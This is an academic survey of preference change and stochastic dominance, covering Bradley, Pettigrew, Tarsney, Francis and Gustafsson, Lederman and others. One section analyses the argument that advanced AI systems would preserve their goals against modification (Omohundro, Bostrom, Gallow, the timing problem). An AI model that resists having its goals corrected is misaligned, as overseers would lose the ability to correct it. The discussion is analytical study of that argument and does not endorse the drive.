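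Stigler and Becker also claim that tastes are similar from person to person. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment named after their article, used their framework to study people's attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence after a randomised change in their opportunities. It found considerable differences between individuals at any one time. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences to skills and circumstances, but only case by case.

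### Agents whose values change

Even if constant tastes explain a great deal, an agent may not need them. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli mention a child who wanted to become a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. They distinguish fundamental changes from those that come from new information. As an example of the latter, someone who has always wanted to fill gaps in the literature may decide to write a philosophy book when she learns of such a gap. In a fundamental change, what a person wants changes without any new information about something she already wanted.

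Some people choose such changes. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes someone who decides to have a child and predicts that she will come to value the child for its own sake, although she may not even like children now. Bostrom also considers that something deeper in her may stay constant, such as a wish to become a person who cares about someone else in this way. But we can call her an agent without finding a constant wish. Requiring lifelong stability might imply that she stops being an agent when she becomes a mother.

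Formal models of preference change differ in what they hold fixed. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three of them. Imagine a woman choosing between a walk and a museum. A dry walk is worth 10 to her, a wet walk 0, and the museum 6 in any weather. She puts the chance of rain at 0.3, so the walk has an expected utility of 7 and she prefers it. Each model allows a different route to the museum:

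- In classical conditioning, only her information changes. She learns that it will rain, and the value of the walk falls to 0.
- In Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, her beliefs can also shift without her learning any fact for certain. A look at the sky raises her probability of rain to 0.5, and the value of the walk falls to 5.
- In generalized conditioning, her fundamental desires can change as well. Her forecast stays at 0.3, but she has come to like the museum more. It is now worth 8, which beats the walk's 7.

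Stigler and Becker's assumption excludes the last of these. Bradley argued in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) that changes of preference are partly a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, and that desires and information do not produce them mechanically.

Dietrich and List (2011) also object that standard models leave no room for genuine preference change. In their model, options differ along many dimensions, and only those that currently motivate the agent affect her ranking. Suppose a commuter scores a car 4 for speed and 1 for price, and a train 2 for each. If only speed and price matter to her and she adds up the scores, she prefers the car by 5 to 4. Then she begins to care about emissions, on which the car scores 0 and the train 3. She now prefers the train by 7 to 5, although she always knew what cars emit. The model still rules out some reversals. If she had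 begun to care about safety instead, and the car and the train were equally safe, she would still have preferred the car.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people who expect to change should choose by taking a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose a woman now assigns a utility of 2 to having a child and 5 to remaining childless. If she became a mother, she would assign 9 to her life with the child, and if she remained childless, she would assign 5 to that life. If her present and future selves count equally, having a child scores 5.5 and remaining childless 5. If her present self has a weight of 0.7, the scores are 4.1 and 5. She can therefore choose sensibly even though her ranking will change, but the result depends on the weights and on whether the utilities of different selves can be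 compared at all. She could also come to weight her selves differently, so even this rule may not be stable.

### Gradual and explicable change

Agents can change their values, so perhaps agency requires only that the changes be gradual. A simple version of this condition lets at most one pair of options switch order each day. If the ranking has no ties and stays transitive, that pair must be adjacent, so any two options that start more than k places apart are still in the same order after k days. This allows definite predictions about the near future but not the distant future. A ranking of ten options has 45 pairs, so it can reverse completely in 45 days.

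Even small changes in preference can be hard to predict. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, Lane prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she has to change another preference to avoid a cycle. She can move Britney above Bowie or the Bee Gees above Britney. Both repairs are equally small, so the wish to change as little as possible does not settle which one she will make. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's model with a rival by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Both models describe how a ranking should adjust to remain consistent when part of it changes. Grüne-Yanoff finds Bradley's model unrealistic and thinks it neglects an important mechanism of change.

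Requiring preferences to change only gradually is too strict as a condition of agency, because a parent's values may change within hours of a child's birth. It is also too lenient, because it admits a system whose ranking changes at random by one pair of options a day, even though that system's conduct has no direction over a few months.

Requiring instead that preference changes be explicable by new information, reasons or experience would exclude too much. A man may lose his taste for a dish he loved in his youth for no reason and still be an agent. The requirement may also exclude nothing, because an observer can nearly always find an explanation afterwards, such as a new dimension that began to matter. It rules anything out only if someone states beforehand which changes it allows, as Dietrich and List do in their model for options that tie on the new dimension.

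A weaker condition that avoids these problems is that a ranking should last as long as the behavior it is supposed to explain, or change by a rule that one could state in advance. A preference that explains why someone crosses town for a book has to last about an hour. One that explains a career has to last for years, unless we know how it will change. A creature whose ranking changed at random every second could finish tying a shoelace only by luck. It might still flinch or blink according to its current preference, and anyone who treats agency as a matter of degree can count this as a very small amount of agency.

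### Whether rational agents keep their goals

An agent may try to keep its preferences stable even if it doesn't have to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve their utility functions unless their designers counteract this tendency. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals when it learns something new.

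*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates the argument with a machine that only wants to produce paperclips and is considering whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine has to evaluate this choice by its present goal. Switching would stop it from making paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

The argument depends on how the machine evaluates its future. Let U₀ be its present utility function, Uₜ the one it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at t. A machine that maximizes the sum of U₀(sₜ) over time has a reason to protect U₀. One that maximizes the sum of Uₜ(sₜ) has a reason to give itself a very easy goal, such as the moon existing. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* also notes that a machine will avoid an action that alters its utility function only if it can predict that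 the action will do so.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might save storage by deleting a part of its utility function that it expects never to need. It might adopt a desire for revenge, or for keeping its promises, and let others verify this so that they will not attack it or will agree to deal with it. If a more powerful AI ordered the paperclip machine to change its goal, and obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the machine would serve its present goal better by giving that goal up.

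Because of such exceptions, *Closest stable alternative preferences* calls it only "almost a theorem" that a system which maximizes expected utility is stable under self-modification. The post adds that systems which do not yet maximize expected utility are under pressure to turn themselves into systems that do, and that this pressure grows with the number of related decisions they face. But a system that roughly maximizes one utility function may end up maximizing a different one, so pressure to become stable does not always favor keeping the present goal.

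In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tested how far the argument holds for an agent whose desires are unknown. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. In one of his cases, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about which of a or b she gets. If she prefers a, changing her desires makes no difference to her, and if she prefers b, she will want to keep them, so she never has a reason to change them.

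If she may also care about the change itself, three results are relevant: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. She keeps her desires if one of the first two is the best of the three. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to do so. If the values of the three results are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 2/3. With n options open to her if she keeps her desires, it would be n/(n + 1). The bias arises because, if she keeps her present desires, she can use them to choose the best of several results, whereas if she changes them, her choice will depend on her new desires.

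Gallow does not think this holds in every case. Suppose Sia's only goal is to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it gives her the sole goal of pressing the right-hand button, and pressing that one restores her original goal. She can never press the left button if she insists on keeping her goal, but she will press it every other time if she lets the goal change. Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, so he can say only that keeping one's desires is more likely than changing them in a great many decisions. He also sets aside whether an AI system would have desires at all and whether its training would make some desires more likely than others. His result is evidence for a limited bias toward keeping desires, which may be weak or absent in a system trained to accept correction.

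### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality, because their arguments are meant to cover agents whose ends may be arbitrary.

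Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all Monday but does not press it. On Tuesday she no longer cares about the wall and stops painting. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time, since she worked towards the goal on Monday and no longer had it on Tuesday.

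Critics reply that Marian was irrational on Monday, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one unless she went on wanting it, so keeping the goal was a necessary means. If she had thrown away her brushes on Monday evening, everyone would call that irrational. According to the paper, throwing away the brushes is different because she would wake up on Tuesday with a goal she could not achieve, whereas if she loses the goal, she has nothing left to fail at.

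The critics have the stronger argument, because people can be means-irrational without ever failing. A climber who deliberately leaves her rope at home is irrational when she sets out, even if a stranger at the foot of the cliff lends her one. Her rationality depends on whether she takes the means she believes necessary while she has the goal. Marian's goal on Monday was also about the wall, which would be unpainted on Wednesday whether or not she still cared. Southan, who has defended the paper against such objections, holds that an agent can foresee that its present goal will fail and still regard that failure as irrelevant to a future in which it no longer has the goal. This is consistent, but many people would doubt that someone so untroubled about the wall really wanted it blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some philosophers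 hold that part of having an intention or a desire is tending to take suitable means.

Another possible reply grants that Marian was not irrational at any single moment. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, holds that someone's rationality over time depends on more than her rationality at each moment. Someone who always prefers to listen to the radio a little longer may never write her book, although no particular minute of listening was a mistake. But she wants to write the book the whole time, whereas Marian's desire for a blue wall does not last. Applying the idea to Marian would require showing that her Monday goal still gives her some reason to act on Tuesday, which is the point in dispute.

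The timing problem matters less for predicting behavior. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he claims only that dropping it is not irrational. A machine that maximizes the sum of U₀(sₜ) will usually protect its utility function, whether or not failing to do so would be irrational. Whether anyone will build such a machine, or train one by accident, is an empirical question.

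## Stochastic dominance: from ranking outcomes to ranking gambles

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to predict a machine's choices, even if its preferences never change. Suppose a machine prefers $120 to $50 and $50 to nothing. It will then take a certain $120 over a certain $50. But we can't tell from the ranking whether it will give up a certain $50 for a coin flip that pays $120 on heads and nothing on tails, because the coin flip is not one of the ranked outcomes. Most real choices are more like this one than like a choice between certainties. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms avoid the problem by starting from a ranking of all gambles. A more cautious approach starts from the ranking of outcomes and adds only stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone disputes.

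### Two kinds of dominance

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, imagine a choice between two gambles on one toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $4 | $2 |
| Gamble B | $1 | $3 |

One gamble statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. The states here are heads and tails. A does not statewise dominate B, because B pays more on tails. But A offers better chances of getting more money:

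| Chance of getting at least | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Gamble B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

First-order stochastic dominance, usually just called stochastic dominance, compares these chances. A stochastically dominates B if

P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every outcome x, and P(A ≥ x) > P(B ≥ x) for some x,

where P(A ≥ x) is the probability that A yields an outcome at least as preferred as x. The principle of stochastic dominance requires a system to prefer the gamble that dominates.

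In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell traces the principle to two simpler ideas. Let B′ be a gamble that pays $3 on heads and $1 on tails. It gives each payoff the same probability as B does, so B and B′ are equally good if only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, an assumption Russell calls stochasticism. A pays a dollar more than B′ whichever way the coin falls, so A is better than B′ by statewise dominance. Therefore, A is better than B.

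It is also hard to see how anyone could justify choosing a dominated gamble. As Tarsney (2020) points out in *Exceeding Expectations*, for any result the dominated gamble might bring, the other gamble is at least as likely to bring one at least that good. The best-known theories that give up one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms keep stochastic dominance. Prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose, originally allowed violations of it, and Tarsney thinks this was largely why a later version replaced the original.

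Comparing gambles by statewise dominance is safe only if the choice between them does not affect the probabilities of the states. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that she will either die in the raid or survive it, and that in both cases she would rather not sit in an uncomfortable shelter. Her reasoning fails because sheltering makes her less likely to die.

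There is a second way to define stochastic dominance, which Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) use in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. A dominates B if A has at least as high an expected utility for every utility function that increases with the outcome, and the two gambles do not have the same probabilities. We can see why the definitions agree by writing expected utility in steps. If the possible outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then

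EU(G) = u(x₁) + P(G ≥ x₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + P(G ≥ xₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Each bracket is positive if u is increasing, so a gamble with better chances at every step has a higher expected utility. For the coin toss, the difference in expected utility between A and B is ½[u($2) − u($1)] + ½[u($4) − u($3)], which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. Conversely, if B had the better chance of reaching some amount, a utility function with a big step at that amount and tiny steps elsewhere would favour B. So if all we know about an expected-utility maximizer is how it ranks outcomes, we can predict its choice between two gambles only when one dominates the other.

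### How much dominance leaves open

In the earlier choice between $50 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $120, neither option dominates. The certain $50 gives a better chance of at least $50 (1 against 1/2), and the coin flip gives a better chance of at least $120 (1/2 against 0). Two machines that rank the three amounts in the same order can therefore choose differently. A machine whose utility equals the amount of money takes the coin flip, which has an expected utility of 60 against 50. A machine whose utility is the square root of the amount takes the $50, which has a utility of about 7.1 against 5.5 for the coin flip.

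Dominance therefore leaves many pairs of gambles unranked even when a system ranks every outcome. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives an example with three gambles, whose chances of the best, middle and worst prizes are: A (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and C (0.7, 0, 0.3). B dominates A, but dominance does not rank C against either of them, because C has the highest chance of both the best prize and the worst.

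Stochastic dominance allows someone who cares only about saving as many lives as possible to prefer a 0.51 chance of saving ten people to a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this too. Tarsney notes that, for a given ranking of outcomes, the axioms allow an agent to prefer one gamble to another exactly when the second does not dominate the first. So the axioms exclude no more than dominance does for any single choice, but they do exclude some combinations of preferences that dominance allows.

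The Allais choices show the difference. In a well-known version with bigger prizes, the hundred tickets pay as follows:

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option, first choice | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky option, first choice | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Safe option, second choice | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Risky option, second choice | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

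As with the smaller prizes, many people play safe in the first choice and take the risk in the second, which breaks independence.

But it does not break dominance. Consider risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends. It adds up the same steps as expected utility, but replaces each probability p with a weight w(p), where w increases from 0 to 1:

V(G) = u(x₁) + w(P(G ≥ x₂))[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(P(G ≥ xₙ))[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

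If w(p) = p, V is expected utility. If w(p) = p², a small chance of doing better gets less weight than its probability. Give the three prizes utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the safe option has a V of 1 and the risky one 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the safe option ranks higher. In the second, the safe option has a V of 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky one 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, so the risky option ranks higher. Yet someone who follows this rule never chooses a dominated gamble, because a better chance of reaching any step can only raise V.

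So a system that always respects dominance may still not maximize expected utility. An observer who assumes that it does, and infers its utilities from its first Allais choice, will wrongly predict that it will choose the safer gamble in the second too.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney defends the view that rationality requires only that we avoid dominated options when choosing under risk. The case of the thousand lives seems to be a counterexample. He answers that an agent is usually uncertain about much besides the gamble she faces, and that this uncertainty can make one option dominate another.

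Imagine an agent who wants the world as a whole to contain as much value as possible, counted in lives. She can do nothing, or she can take a gamble that saves two people or kills one, with equal probability. If we look at the gamble alone, neither option dominates. But she does not know how much value the world contains apart from this choice. Let the density β(y) describe her uncertainty about that background total, and pick any threshold x. The gamble lifts the overall total to x if it saves two people and the background lies at most two below x. It drops the total below x if it kills someone and the background lies less than one above x. So it improves her chance of reaching x when

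½ ∫ β(y) dy from x − 2 to x is greater than ½ ∫ β(y) dy from x to x + 1.

The interval on the left is twice as long. If β never changes by more than a factor of two within a distance of three, the inequality holds at every threshold, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

The result requires the background value to be independent of her choice and of the gamble's outcome, and to add to the gamble's payoff. The background must also be widely spread compared with the stakes and have thick tails, meaning that the ratio |β′(x)|/β(x) stays below a finite limit. A normal distribution fails this test because, far from its centre, it drops ever more steeply relative to its height. The 2018 version of *Exceeding Expectations* argues that a reasonable agent's uncertainty about the value of the universe has thick tails. Otherwise she would have to think one astronomically bad total vastly more probable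 than a total one unit worse, although nothing she knows distinguishes them.

The effect is strong even with modest uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the background total lies between −500 and +500 lives, and her uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides. The gamble still has a 0.5 chance of killing one person, but it now has a chance p of saving two people and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. According to Tarsney, it stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226. Above that second threshold, every agent who prefers a higher total to a lower one should take the gamble, however cautious she is about totals.

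Working separately, Pomatto and colleagues found that whenever one gamble has a higher average payoff than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the first dominate the second. No background risk can make a gamble with a lower average payoff dominant. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make taking the bet dominate declining it. They consider a risk of this size quite plausible for someone who might lose a job or whose house might fall in value.

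Background uncertainty does much less to make a gamble dominate when the gamble offers a tiny chance of a vast payoff. If the agent's gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two, its expected value would be positive for any p above 0.00025, but it would dominate doing nothing only above about 0.0030047, twelve times as high. A bigger prize cannot always make up for a smaller chance. Suppose the agent can either save ten people for certain or take a chance p of saving astronomically many, and the middle half of her background distribution is a billion lives wide. The gamble can raise her chance of reaching any given total by at most p, whatever the prize. Saving ten people for certain raises her chance of reaching a total near the middle by about ten in a billion. So the gamble cannot dominate if p is below roughly one in a hundred million. This lets her refuse the mugger in a story by Bostrom,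 who asks for her wallet and promises an ever larger reward tomorrow. Once she thinks the promise improbable enough, no increase in the reward can oblige her to hand over the wallet.

All of this applies to an agent who cares about the overall total. If she cares only about the difference she makes, the background is not part of her outcomes, and the gamble that saves two or kills one remains undominated. Here too, what a condition on preferences excludes depends on how we describe the outcomes.

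### Opaque sweetening

So far, every pair of outcomes has been ranked in one direction or the other. Recall the traveller with a preferential gap between Lisbon and Barcelona, which persists when either trip becomes ten euros cheaper. A friend will book a trip for her by tossing a coin, and she can choose between two ways of doing it:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | Lisbon | Barcelona |
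| Discount | Barcelona, €10 off | Lisbon, €10 off |

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised cases of this kind, now known as opaque sweetening. Both bookings give her a half chance of a trip at least as good as full-price Lisbon and a half chance of one at least as good as full-price Barcelona, but only the discount booking gives her any chance of a cheaper trip. Stochastic dominance therefore requires her to prefer the discount booking. Yet she already knows that she won't prefer the trip it gives her to the one the full-price booking would have given her. If the coin lands heads, she won't prefer discounted Barcelona to Lisbon, and if it lands tails, she won't prefer discounted Lisbon to Barcelona.

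Some philosophers conclude that she need not prefer the discount booking. Francis and Gustafsson call the principle behind this conclusion statewise maximality. On this principle, if she may reasonably lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over another's in every state, she may also reasonably lack a preference for the first gamble over the second. Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, on which an option is permissible if its result is not worse than that of any alternative in any state.

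Bales and colleagues support their view with a different choice, in which one booking gives the traveller discounted Lisbon whichever way the coin falls and a second gives her full-price Lisbon on heads and Barcelona on tails. They think she should obviously take the first, because it is better on heads and no worse on tails. Stochastic dominance does not imply this, since only the second booking gives her any chance of Barcelona.

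But a rule that always prefers a gamble when it is sometimes better and never worse leads in a circle. Francis and Gustafsson show this with three equally likely states. Write L+ for discounted Lisbon, L for Lisbon at full price and B for Barcelona:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | L+ | B | L |
| Gamble 2 | L | L+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | L | L+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1 and no worse in any other state. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. Yet all three offer the same chances of the same trips. The rule meant to explain the obvious choice therefore ranks these gambles in a cycle, so it cannot be right in general. In their dispute with Hare, Bales and colleagues rely on a weaker principle that only permits choices, so it does not require anyone to follow the cycle.

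A separate argument for statewise maximality is that the traveller may adopt the attitude she knows she would have with full information, and once she knows how the coin landed, she will not prefer the discounted trip. Francis and Gustafsson reply that she may not always adopt that attitude. Suppose one ticket gives her the discount on heads and another gives it to her on tails, with Lisbon as the destination in every case. She should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though she knows she won't be once she learns how the coin landed. They also point out that someone deciding whether to bet on a coin knows in advance that one of the two possible bets would turn out better than not betting, but this doesn't mean she may bet.

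Another defence of the principle is that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to, so a preference between gambles must rest on a preference between outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson accept the premise but reject the conclusion. In their version of the example, someone has a gap between a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and one as a poet, which is more fulfilling, and an extra dollar of salary replaces the discount. The sweetened gamble offers the same chance of a fulfilling career and pays a dollar more on average, so it is better in one of the respects she cares about and no worse in the other. This reasoning seems right for people whose gap comes from weighing separate considerations, as the traveller's does with price and architecture. It is less clear for a system whose gap doesn't arise that way.

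### From coin flips to dominance

Francis and Gustafsson also try to prove that the traveller must prefer the discount booking. They use transitivity and the sure-thing principle, on which we can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Call someone coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it makes no difference to her which of them comes with heads and which with tails. Suppose she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and also between Y and Z, whichever two equally likely states we use in place of heads and tails. Consider four gambles over three such states:

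| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | X | Z | Y |
| G₂ | Y | Z | X |
| G₃ | Z | Y | X |
| G₄ | Z | X | Y |

G₁ and G₂ differ only by a swap of X and Y, so she is indifferent between them. Moving from G₂ to G₃ swaps Y and Z, and moving from G₃ to G₄ swaps X and Y, so she must be indifferent between G₁ and G₄ too. Both of these gambles give Y in state 3. If we ignore that state, they differ only by a swap of X and Z, so she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

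Now let Y be something far worse than either holiday, such as food poisoning at home. Few people would deny that she should be coin-flip indifferent between Lisbon and food poisoning, since one is better than the other and there is no gap between them. The same goes for food poisoning and Barcelona, so she is coin-flip indifferent between Lisbon and Barcelona. She can then swap the two cities in the full-price booking at no loss, putting Barcelona on heads and Lisbon on tails. The discount booking gives her a better outcome than that gamble in both states.

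Someone who makes the Allais choices will reject the sure-thing principle. Francis and Gustafsson are aware of this and think the Allais choices are irrational. But even a person who follows the risk-weighted rule can reach their conclusion by accepting Russell's stochasticism directly. On that view, the full-price booking and its swapped version are equally good because they have the same probabilities, and the rest of the argument follows. Defenders of statewise maximality have to deny that the two are equally good. They must hold that it matters which trip comes with which side of a fair coin, even to someone who has no interest in the coin itself. This is implausible enough that most people with preferential gaps would do better to accept the discount.

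### A flaw in the usual formula

The formula for stochastic dominance works for amounts of money but can go wrong when outcomes have gaps between them. Russell imagines Inga, who wants to write in a café with good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere. She has a gap between only the coffee and only the atmosphere, and prefers both together to either alone. The Percolator offers both with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it is closed and she loses most of her writing day. At Quixote's, there is a 1/3 chance of both, a 1/3 chance of only the coffee, and a 1/3 chance of only the atmosphere.

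| Chance of something at least as good as | Both | Coffee only | Atmosphere only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Percolator | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The Percolator dominates by the formula, even though Inga should go to Quixote's if losing the day is bad enough. Nor do all increasing utility functions favor the Percolator, as they are supposed to when it dominates. If having both is worth 10, having one of them 9, and losing the day −100, then Quixote's has an expected utility of about 9.3 and the Percolator about −27.

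The formula misses the chance of getting coffee or atmosphere or both, which is 1 at Quixote's and only 2/3 at the Percolator. Russell therefore considers comparing the chances of every set of outcomes that is closed upwards, meaning that if it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. This handles Inga's case and every other case with finitely many outcomes, but it can fail when there are infinitely many. Suppose someone values any extra love, however little, above any amount of money, and the amount of love in her life is random and independent of whether she picks up a $100 bill lying in front of her. Each upward-closed set has the same probability whether or not she picks up the bill, although picking it up is obviously better.

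Russell's final definition returns to the original idea. Gamble A dominates gamble B if we can pair their possible results, without changing either gamble's probabilities, so that A's result is always at least as good as B's, and no pairing makes B's result always at least as good as A's. The Percolator does not dominate Quixote's, because no result at Quixote's is as bad as a lost day. The traveller's discount booking still dominates the full-price one, because we can pair discounted Lisbon with full-price Lisbon and discounted Barcelona with full-price Barcelona.

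### Negative dominance

A person with preferential gaps faces another puzzle, even if she accepts stochastic dominance. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, introduces Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. She has a gap between keeping what she has and either of two trades: giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. In Lederman's Hard Game, a coin toss decides which trade she makes. On average she will gain one marble and one matchstick, and she would happily accept one of each as a gift. The puzzle is whether she should prefer playing the game to keeping what she has.

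Lederman thinks not, and proposes a principle called negative dominance: a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one of the second. Mira likes neither trade better than what she has, and she isn't interested in coin tosses for their own sake, so he finds it mysterious why she would want to play. For complete preferences the principle is trivial, since it only forbids preferring a gamble whose best outcome is no better than the other gamble's worst. It also permits the traveller to prefer the discount booking, because she prefers discounted Lisbon to Lisbon, so it is weaker than statewise maximality. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that a theory can combine negative dominance with stochastic dominance.

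In Mira's case, it cannot be combined with independence. The pair (s, m) denotes a gain of s matchsticks and m marbles. If Mira cares equally about each additional marble or matchstick and is neutral about risk, she is indifferent between a gamble that involves only one of the goods and getting its average payoff for certain.

1. She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0), and likewise for an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
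2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and the roll of a four-sided die with all four of these results.
3. Now add four marbles to the result (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to the result (0, −4). The results become (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and she prefers the improved die roll to what she has.
4. Both (4, 0) and (4, −4) bring four matchsticks, so she is indifferent between an even chance of them and their average, (4, −2). In the same way (−4, 4) and (0, 4) average out to (−2, 4). By independence, she can replace each pair with its average, which turns the die roll into the Hard Game.

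So independence requires Mira to prefer the Hard Game, but negative dominance rules this out. Lederman develops a theory that replaces independence with a weaker form of it. He suggests that it matters that Mira gets many marbles only when she loses matchsticks, and that averages leave this out.

Francis and Gustafsson give up negative dominance instead. They imagine a job offer with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a mystery package, equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone may have no preference between the plain offer and either possible package. But the mystery package averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so if she values money and vacation at a constant rate, she would presumably prefer the plain offer to the mystery package. They think negative dominance gives too much weight to which outcome she prefers overall, and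 too little to the money and vacation she actually cares about.

The example is persuasive, but it uses the kind of averaging that Lederman questions. Playing twice also changes the Hard Game. Two rounds give Mira a 50% chance of gaining two marbles and two matchsticks, which she does prefer to what she has, so negative dominance no longer forbids her to play. She might reasonably decline one round but accept two. Whichever view is right, two people could share Mira's preferences among outcomes that are certain, and both respect stochastic dominance, yet one could play a single round while the other kept her marbles.

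### A dominance argument against incompleteness

Perhaps preferential gaps are themselves the problem. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue for this in *Share the Sugar*, which they have since revised as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Their argument concerns what is good, not just what someone prefers. Assume that the life of an artist and that of a banker are incomparable, in that neither is better and a slight improvement to one does not make it better than the other. A coin toss will settle the lives of two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben:

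| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann an artist, Ben a banker | Ann a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, with slightly better lives | Both bankers |

For both Ann and Ben, lottery 1 offers an even chance of an artist's life or a banker's life, and lottery 2 offers the same chances with a slightly better artist's life. Lottery 2 stochastically dominates for each of them, so it seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, an artist and a banker are no worse than two artists with slightly improved lives, or than two bankers. Neither possible result of lottery 2 is therefore better than either possible result of lottery 1, so by negative dominance, lottery 2 is not better.

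We can avoid the contradiction by denying that the lives are incomparable, by denying that a lottery must be better overall when it gives each person better prospects, or by rejecting negative dominance. Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting negative dominance is the most natural way out for people who believe in incomparable lives, especially those who think that the two lives do have a ranking but that it is indeterminate which ranking is correct. Lottery 2 contains the same expected number of artists and bankers as lottery 1, and the artists are a little better off. So if we add up the value of the lives, lottery 2 is better on every admissible ranking.

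Bales and colleagues cannot avoid the argument this way, because statewise maximality implies negative dominance, so the argument is a serious challenge to their view. For others, it mainly shows what they have to give up to keep preferential gaps. It does not show that a system with such gaps would behave erratically, and it applies to a system's own preferences only if the system cares about several people, or about several things that it could treat in the same way.

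### What a system needs in order to obey dominance

Avoiding dominated gambles isn't trivial. Suppose a program ranks gambles by their most likely payment. Gamble A pays $10 with probability 0.4, $1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Gamble B pays $10 with probability 0.4 and $2 otherwise. B dominates A, but the program picks A because A's most likely payment is $10 and B's is $2. A program can avoid such mistakes by comparing the gambles' chances of paying at least each amount, which doesn't require calculating utilities.

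An outside observer needs to know what probabilities a system assigns to tell whether it has violated dominance. Suppose it takes B, which pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, over A, which pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails. If it believes that the coin lands tails nine times in ten, it has not violated dominance, because B then has the better chance of paying at least $3. The observer also needs to know what the system counts as an outcome. Tarsney remarks that someone who would rather win a given sum on tails than on heads should include this in the description of the outcomes, and A may then no longer dominate. If we allow such descriptions without limit, no choice can violate dominance. The system's ranking of outcomes also has to stay the same at least until the coin has landed, or it may no longer want the gamble it chose.

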